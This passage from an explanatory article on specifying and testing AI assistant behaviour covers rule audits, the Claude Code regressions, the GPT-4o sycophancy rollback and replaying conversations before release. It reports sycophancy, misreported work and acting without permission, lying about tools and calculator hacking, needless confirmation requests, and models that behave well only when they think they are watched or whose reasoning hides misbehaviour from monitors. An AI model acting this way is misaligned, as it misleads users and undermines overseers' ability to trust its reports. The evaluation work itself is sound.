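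One of the low scores was partly the result of a badly written rule. OpenAI's document told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the rule's wording and the judges, which applied it too narrowly. A team looking only at the score would have concluded that the models were careless about emergencies.

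OpenAI has since published its own audit, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the rise since GPT-4o is due to changes OpenAI made to the Model Spec after training the older models. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the cases by importance or by how often they come up in real use.

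Each test conversation has its own note on what compliance means in that case. Guo and Wolfe found that these notes made grading more accurate, even though the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader. This suggests that a shop with a one-page prompt will need such notes too.

Chan wants developers to report results for every behavior in their documents and to explain how they set target levels. He also warns that pressure to show good results could lead them to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. A product team whose bonus depends on its departure rate would face the same temptation.

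### When two rules conflict

*Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) used one model to check whether another followed custom instructions that people had shared on Reddit. One user had set answers to "concise." When the testing model asked for three paragraphs on a topic, GPT-5 Chat wrote three paragraphs.

Whether that was a departure depends on who set the brevity rule. OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A user's standing preference and the same user's new request are both at the user level, so the ranking doesn't decide between them. Most people would probably want the newer, more specific request to take precedence. If a developer sets the limit, however, it can override the user's request. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test conversations, the developer has restricted a bot to a single haiku per reply "no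 matter what," and when a user asks for three, only a single haiku counts as compliant.

An instruction's position in the context may not show whose it is. Clark and colleagues, for example, supplied the Reddit user's preferences as a system prompt, which normally contains the deployer's rules. A rule should therefore state its exceptions, as in "Two sentences, unless the customer asks for more detail," so that there is little doubt about when it applies.

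Conflicts also occur within a single prompt. In a February 2026 version of the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Mason found an instruction to "ALWAYS use" a to-do-list tool and, in the sections on saving and submitting code, instructions to "NEVER use" it. The software reports no error in such a case, and the model does one or the other. Mason also found 13 sets of overlapping instructions. For example, a rule to read a file before editing it appeared in three places with slightly different wording. Those copies agreed at the time, but an edit to one of them could create a new contradiction.

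A reviewer can look for a conflict between two rules by trying to describe a concrete situation in which both apply and no reply could satisfy both, then checking whether an exception elsewhere resolves it. Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 do this for groups of related rules in the Model Spec. It reported 13 conflicts, and human reviewers confirmed five. When the model was not required to describe such a situation, it reported 221 conflicts, of which only three held up. In one confirmed case, a developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. One rule forbids adding a comment, and another requires the assistant to point out the false premise.

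The shop's "no commitments" rule conflicts with the line in its prompt that reads "always resolve the complaint." The manager should record that the refund rule takes priority, preferably by writing an exception into the complaint rule: "resolve the complaint, except by committing the shop to a payment." Another option is to number the instructions by priority and have the model work out which ones to follow. In a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues with up to 12 priority levels, leading models of early 2026 got only about 40% of tasks right. The scoring was strict, since one missed instruction failed the whole task, and newer models may do better. With a plain exception, the model doesn't have to rank the instructions, and the grader applies the same rule as the model.

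### Telling a departure from a defect

When a conversation appears to break a rule, someone should try to write a reply that satisfies every rule that applied. If they can, the system departed from its specification. If nobody can, the specification is defective, and the case should not count as a departure because no reply could have complied. If two people write incompatible replies and each believes only their own complies, the rule is ambiguous and its definition needs another borderline case.

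Disagreement among models can also point to flaws in a specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models requests that pitted one value against another. Three models, including one of the five, judged the answers against the Model Spec. All five models failed in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where their answers were similar. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer, and a closer reading of such cases found contradictions and ambiguous wording in the spec.

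Xie and colleagues point out that the clue can mislead in both directions. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and a real contradiction stays hidden if they all happen to resolve it the same way. Models can also share a bad habit, so that none of them writes an acceptable reply even though one exists.

### Rules that come from reading transcripts

Some of the table will change once grading begins, however carefully the manager fills it in. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this *criteria drift*. They watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a task in which a model extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading.

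Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that only most entries had to be proper nouns. Another had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike." One participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

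The study was small, with nine people and one task, and its models are long out of date. But the finding is about how people form judgments, so better models don't obviously change it, and recent work still builds on it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, describes a scoring tool based on the premise that users discover their criteria by engaging with outputs.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing two attempts at a task can reveal a gap in a rubric. Someone asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses live formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update when the data changes. A rubric that checks only the totals gives both full marks, and its author may not think of the difference until they compare the two attempts.

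Their rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, against 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the input file alone. Most of that gap probably didn't come from revising the rubrics, because the better rubrics also drew on a reference solution and about four in five needed no revision. More direct evidence comes from 27 tasks where comparing attempts by three different models led to a revision. In those tasks, the share of required fixes that the rubric covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Reviewing agents checked 19 of these revisions and judged that 11 made the rubric better and four made it worse. Some revisions were wrong because they accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

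A team can do the same thing by hand. After reading fifty transcripts in which the assistant says "I've passed this to our team," the shop's manager may discover that the assistant has no tool for passing messages on, and write a rule that nobody would have thought of beforehand. The manager may also see the assistant often say "you should be fine" about refunds and decide, after the twentieth case, that this isn't really a promise. That decision could be a sensible clarification, or it could lower the standard to fit what the model does, so the record should include the reason for each change.

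Each change also calls for a new version number and a second review of the conversations already graded. Otherwise, the departure rate may fall between March and April only because the manager changed the definition of a promise.

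## What review and testing before release catch and miss

With checkable rules, the kettle shop's manager can test a new version of the assistant before any customer talks to it. Companies that build AI systems check new versions in several ways. Programmers review each other's code, often with a model reviewing it too. *Unit tests* run one piece of the software on its own, and *end-to-end tests* run the whole product the way a user would. *Offline evaluations* give the system a fixed set of tasks and grade the results. In *dogfooding*, employees try the new version in their daily work. In an *A/B test*, a small group of real users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups.

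These checks do stop bad releases. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

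OpenAI was already measuring this kind of dishonesty in its audit of ChatGPT traffic, where misrepresented work is one of the 20 categories. Nobody can check how the canceled model would have treated real users. Failures that testing catches usually stay private, while those it misses may become public incidents, so public incidents can show how testing fails but not how often.

### Three changes to Claude Code

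In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Live in 2026 | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Avoid long waits in which the program seemed frozen | Less intelligent answers |
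| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Make resumed sessions faster and cheaper | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Make the model less wordy | Worse code |

Anthropic's evaluations detected the loss in quality from lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts this among the problems that internal checks failed to catch. The evaluations had shown slightly worse results on most tasks, with much less waiting, and the company judged this a good trade-off. Users disagreed, and although they could switch back to high effort, most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind, and a larger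 set of coding tasks probably wouldn't have corrected that.

The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the pattern hard to recognize from inside or outside the company. A developer who used the Opus 4.6 model and never left a session idle might have seen Claude Code get worse on March 4, recover on April 7 and get worse again on April 16. A colleague who left sessions idle would have seen a different pattern. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

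### The caching bug

Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back with every new request so that the model has the reasons for its earlier edits. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, and delete it after a period of inactivity. If a user returns after more than an hour, the cache is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once, at that point, so that the servers would have less text to process.

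After a session had been idle for an hour, Anthropic's code deleted Claude's earlier reasoning again on every turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. The repeated deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

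This change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and dogfooding. One reason is that hardly any test enters the state in which the bug appears. A tester would have had to start a session, leave it for more than an hour, then come back and keep working for several turns, as customers did when they went to a meeting. The faulty code behaved correctly on the first request after the break. A programmer can write a test that simulates the passing of an hour, but only someone who already partly suspects the problem would think to write it.

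Many of Anthropic's employees were also running a different version of the software from its customers, one meant for trying out new features. An internal experiment with how the servers queue messages made the bug harder to reproduce. Even tests of the public version could miss the bug, because an unrelated change in how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. The shop's manager can make the same mistake by testing from a staff account, on a preview page that loads newer help articles than the live site.

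The bug also lay in the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024 and attributed 6.3% of the severe ones to code bugs that spanned several components and 24.5% to configuration. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines in one component is unlikely to notice either kind of fault.

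Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that review misses some bugs because reviewers are weak and have too little context, and that newer models can catch more of them. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

This was only one bug, though, and Anthropic already knew the change contained one. The postmortem gives no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that flagged most changes would have flagged this one too. A more informative test would mix known faulty changes with a larger number of sound ones and count how many of each the model flags.

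### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words, and final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing, so it released the line with the model on April 16.

During the investigation, engineers ran *ablations*, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one does, on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the line. One of many evaluations will often dip by chance, but chance is a weaker explanation when two models drop by the same amount.

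Small drops in performance are hard to detect. Suppose an agent solves 80% of coding tasks before a change and 77% after it. If a team tests each version on a separate set of 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus eight percentage points, so the team couldn't reliably distinguish a three-point drop from chance. It would need roughly 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

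Claude may well have obeyed the length limit perfectly while its code got worse, so the departure rate for the new rule would have looked fine. The same can happen with any rule the shop's manager adds, which is a reason to rerun the tests for all the old rules whenever the prompt changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found similar effects in simpler tasks. Well-meant additions to a prompt changed how strictly the model kept to a data format, how well it cited its sources and how closely it followed instructions, improving some and worsening others.

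Customers noticed Claude Code's decline well before Anthropic explained it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some of those users had data as well as impressions. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing the code toward editing straight away.

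Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure and Anthropic's 3% could both be right, because Anthropic measured the effect of one line of the prompt on one evaluation, while Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in its own work. Still, the gap between them shows that a single evaluation is a poor guide to what a particular customer will experience.

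### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much too eager to please, a tendency usually called *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

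OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy arose in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable replies. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

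Changes can add up to a problem even if they don't interact. Suppose each of three changes raises the share of flattering replies by two percentage points, and a team's evaluation can only detect differences of five points or more. Each change passes on its own, but the combined release is six points worse. To catch this, the team only has to test the combination it is about to release, not every possible one.

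OpenAI did test the combined model. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Earlier tests had looked clean because the changes had not yet been combined, but the final tests passed because none of them measured sycophancy, the behavior that had changed.

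The A/B test used real users' requests, so its inputs were as realistic as they could be. But its metrics were measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up. A model that has learned to please people will tend to score well on measures of how pleased they are, so part of the good result was close to guaranteed. Real traffic would have helped if someone had read a sample of the replies and checked them against the Model Spec's rule.

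OpenAI has experienced staff talk with each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks," and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because the numbers from its evaluations and users were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

This case is a good argument for taking testers seriously, though a weaker one than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about every release, their doubts about this one carried little information. A team can learn more from such unease by asking the tester for the five conversations that felt most wrong, writing down what they have in common as a rule, and grading a few hundred replies from the old and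 new versions against it. Here, a day or two of that work would probably have been enough to measure what felt "slightly off."

OpenAI promised afterward to add sycophancy evaluations and to let problems with deception, hallucination or personality block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra about 17 months later is consistent with that promise, but doesn't prove that the new policy was the reason. A smaller team can do something similar by listing its rules and the test that covers each one, which would reveal gaps such as OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025.

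### Equal scores, different behavior

Machine-learning researchers had described a general version of this problem years earlier. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a training process can often produce many different models that do equally well on the standard test. The paper called this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and the test, rather than any written rules, leave the model's behavior open.

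One of their examples needs only two numbers. In a simple model of an epidemic, early infections grow at a daily rate of about

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both fit the early data equally well. Carried forward, the same equations have about 30% of the population infected at once at the peak in one case, and under 5% in the other.

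D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in working systems. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies performed almost identically on the usual test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated one. Similarly, ten copies of a model that detects eye disease agreed well on images from the camera types they had trained on, but less well on images from a new type.

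A current language model is a very different system, but a deployer faces a similar uncertainty with every model update. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, leaving some of them out of the prompt. The models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and their behavior on these was more likely to get worse when the model changed than on the stated ones. The shop's assistant, for example, might consistently give return deadlines as calendar dates without being instructed to, and then stop after an update.

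In the same experiments, putting every such requirement into the prompt made performance worse, though newer models may cope better with long instructions. A test suite can be much longer than a prompt without confusing the model, so the manager can leave the calendar dates out of the prompt and still test for them.

Standard metrics can also stay level while a system gets worse in ways they don't measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in production. No standard metric in the study detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

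The incidents at Microsoft follow the same pattern. In 14.5% of the severe ones, the service returned a bad answer with no error message. Ordinary monitoring software looks for errors and delays, and a fluent wrong answer causes neither. This helps explain why people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI services' incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues note that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so immature monitoring accounts for some of the gap. The data end in early 2024.

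Some of these failures begin only after release. Chen and colleagues give the example of worn-out graphics chips that produce gibberish. Faults in the serving stack, like those that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, can also begin long after a model has passed its tests.

### Test users and real users

Many teams test an agent by having another model play the customer, as the voice-agent benchmark with simulated callers did. This is fast and repeatable, but the simulated customers are too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than people do, gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more generously than people did.

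*Lost in Simulation* (2026) shows that simulated tests can either underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people, so subtracting a few points from every score would not correct the results. On the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On moderate tasks, their success rate was 60% with simulated users but only 39.0% with people. Simulated tests are still useful for finding failures, because a refund promise made to a simulated customer is a real fault in the assistant. They are much less useful for estimating how often customers will encounter those failures.

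Short test conversations also miss gradual declines like the career-reflection agent's. A model may detect that a test is artificial and behave differently as a result, which Williams and colleagues call evaluation awareness.

A test can also use real records and still measure the wrong thing. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it, a standard measure on which guessing would score 50%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that when researchers there checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2021, it scored 63%. The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those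 patients had sepsis. It missed about two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

Much of the difference came from how the two groups defined sepsis. Epic counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore counted the model as predicting cases that clinicians were already treating. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in, when an alarm would be too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the groups had defined sepsis differently. But Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

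Epic's second version has done better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, where it scored between 82% and 92%. Epic's own figures were 83% to 86%, so this time the vendor's testing was a fair guide to average performance, though a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set its alarm threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its nurses with alarms. Even with each site's own threshold, between 74% and 87% of the alarms were false. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version.

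### Releasing to a few users first

Teams often limit the damage from problems that testing misses by using a *canary release*, which gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sending the new version 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. During that time the team watches response times, error rates and user feedback, and returns to the old version if they get worse.

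This is sensible for a change that breaks something obvious, but it would have helped less in either of the incidents above. The caching bug produced no error messages and affected only people who returned to an idle session. Early feedback on the GPT-4o update was favorable, and OpenAI released it because of good feedback.

A short canary release also yields very few cases for a rule that seldom applies. If the shop sends about 200 replies a week about refunds, a release covering 5% to 10% of its traffic for two days would include only about three to six of them. If the new version promised refunds in 5% of such replies, the manager would have roughly a 15% to 25% chance of seeing even one promise, assuming someone read every reply. A longer or larger release would improve those odds, but each additional reply would go to a customer who might be promised money the shop never agreed to pay.

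## Replaying real conversations through a new model before release

A shop that has run an assistant for a few months already has thousands of real conversations. It can replay them through a new version to see what that version would have written, without sending the answers to any customer. Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation* and tested it on four releases of the models behind ChatGPT.

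### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and drop everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. OpenAI uses an automated audit for this.
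4. Add whatever turns up to the list of tracked categories, freeze the grader's instructions, and count. The rate in the simulated replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

In the kettle case, the customer describes the crack, the old assistant apologizes, and the customer asks for a refund. The replay keeps those three messages, and the new version writes the fourth.

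Replay gives the shop far more cases than a small release would. Three months of logs contain about 2,600 replies about refunds, while a two-day canary release would produce only a handful. A new version that promised refunds in 5% of such replies would do so about 130 times in the replay.

A team that can redefine a promise after seeing the live data can make almost any forecast look good. Freezing the graders prevents this, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a grader misses half of all refund promises both before and after release, the forecast will match the observed rate, but both will be too low.

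The method simulates only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. The new model may therefore repeat a refund promise that the old model made. Replay would also miss a new model that makes such a promise only after ten turns of its own replies. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but that may not hold for a product with longer or more repetitive conversations. Replay does cover the late turns of real sessions, where the career-reflection agent followed its length limit least often.

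### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They graded replies for the 20 categories of unwanted behavior that OpenAI tracks in ChatGPT. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been released.

The researchers mainly compared replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these prompts in its launch decisions. Both methods covered nine categories of prohibited content. Across three releases, the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 13 times. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

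Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism and that test could not show a change in either direction. This is a weakness of a fixed test, but it accounts for much of the gap between the two methods. Without the extremism cases, replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

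### Predicting the rates

A forecast of the actual rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports fairly close forecasts, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Forecasts and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are many times more common than others, so any method that roughly separated the common categories from the rare ones would score well.

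A harder test is whether replay does better than assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the rates already observed for GPT-5.2. These are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
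| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Last release |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Last release |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Last release |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Last release |

Replay won in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The team scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real result, in which $K$ of $N$ replies showed the behavior:

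$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

A lower score is better. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to replay about 66% of the time ($p = 0.66$), so the test gives no reason to prefer replay overall. Replay's large gain on lying about tools and large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel, and most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. The score gives most weight to common behaviors, so rare but serious categories such as self-harm hardly affect it.

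Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate than a no-change guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those are the categories a safety team most needs to know about. But selecting categories because their rates changed guarantees that the no-change guess is wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

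Although the two methods are equally accurate on average, they aren't equally useful, because only replay can predict a change from last month's rate. Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. A team that trusted that prediction could have fixed the problem or delayed the release, but replay would also have falsely reassured the team about calculator hacking.

The team registered its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The reported forecasts are from the April set, so the team made them without seeing the results, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide on the release. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either the last release's rates ($p = 0.64$) or the difficult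 prompts ($p = 0.13$).

The April forecasts looked much better when compared with the difficult prompts ($p = 0.006$). Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favored replay. Correcting them raised the p-value to 0.047. They don't treat this result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

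In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user who sees that ChatGPT ran a search may think the answer came from a source that the model never consulted. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forum commenter Jayjader quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

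Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5 conversations through GPT-5.1, and their audit found calculator hacking. The same audit would have found it before release, which is the best argument for including this step. The GPT-5 conversations did not need to contain the new failure, because ordinary requests were enough to elicit it from GPT-5.1. But this is one fairly common behavior, and the auditors already knew it existed, so the result is little evidence of how reliably an audit would find the next new failure.

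The worst forecast was for the same behavior in GPT-5.4. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Replay also got the direction wrong, predicting a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate rose.

An error like this can arise because the simulated environment differs from the live product or because the conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Apart from chance, any difference between these simulated replies and the ones GPT-5.4 had actually sent must come from the environment. They then compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of the change in conversations.

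The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the live product's, and has since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a pipeline but can't control how users' requests change. Rates drift even within one release, so the newest conversations are probably the best to replay.

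Any deployer can run the first of these checks before relying on a forecast. The shop would replay its *current* assistant on its own past conversations and grade both the original and the replayed replies. If the live assistant promised refunds in 5% of cases and the replayed one does so in 1%, something is wrong with the replay, perhaps a missing help article, and its forecast for the new version isn't very reliable yet.

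OpenAI has kept using the method and running into the same difficulty. In its report on GPT-5.5, it warned that the estimates probably had "meaningful bias". By the next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against actual results. It now compares the simulated new model with the simulated old one, so that some of the environment's faults affect both equally. This makes the predicted change more trustworthy than either rate alone. The comparison doesn't help with step five, which requires a team to keep the old pipeline running long enough to grade its forecast.

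### Whether the model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer before release than after, if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Replay should reduce this problem because its prompts come from real users who wanted an answer.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. In one measure, a separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. In another, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

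| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests, six groups | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The traditional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py." When the detector mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

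The first column shows only that GPT-5.2 could tell the difference when asked, not that it noticed unprompted or acted differently as a result. The second column is closer to what matters. OpenAI's research on metagaming describes a version of its o3 model that was told not to use code for a calculation. The model considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone might inspect the conversation, and obeyed. A model that follows rules for that reason may stop following them when it believes nobody is watching.

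Replay predicted changes better than the difficult prompts did, but probably not because of lower evaluation awareness, since the difficult prompts also came from real conversations. A team that writes its own test dialogues has more to gain from replay.

The result for GPT-5.2 may not carry over to newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater tendency to think about tests rather than a less realistic simulation. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra's advantage over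 Sol in avoiding severe misbehavior was about the same. But the report also finds that Astra's written reasoning reveals less of its misbehavior than earlier models' did, so reasoning that doesn't mention a test is becoming weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

### Agents and their tools

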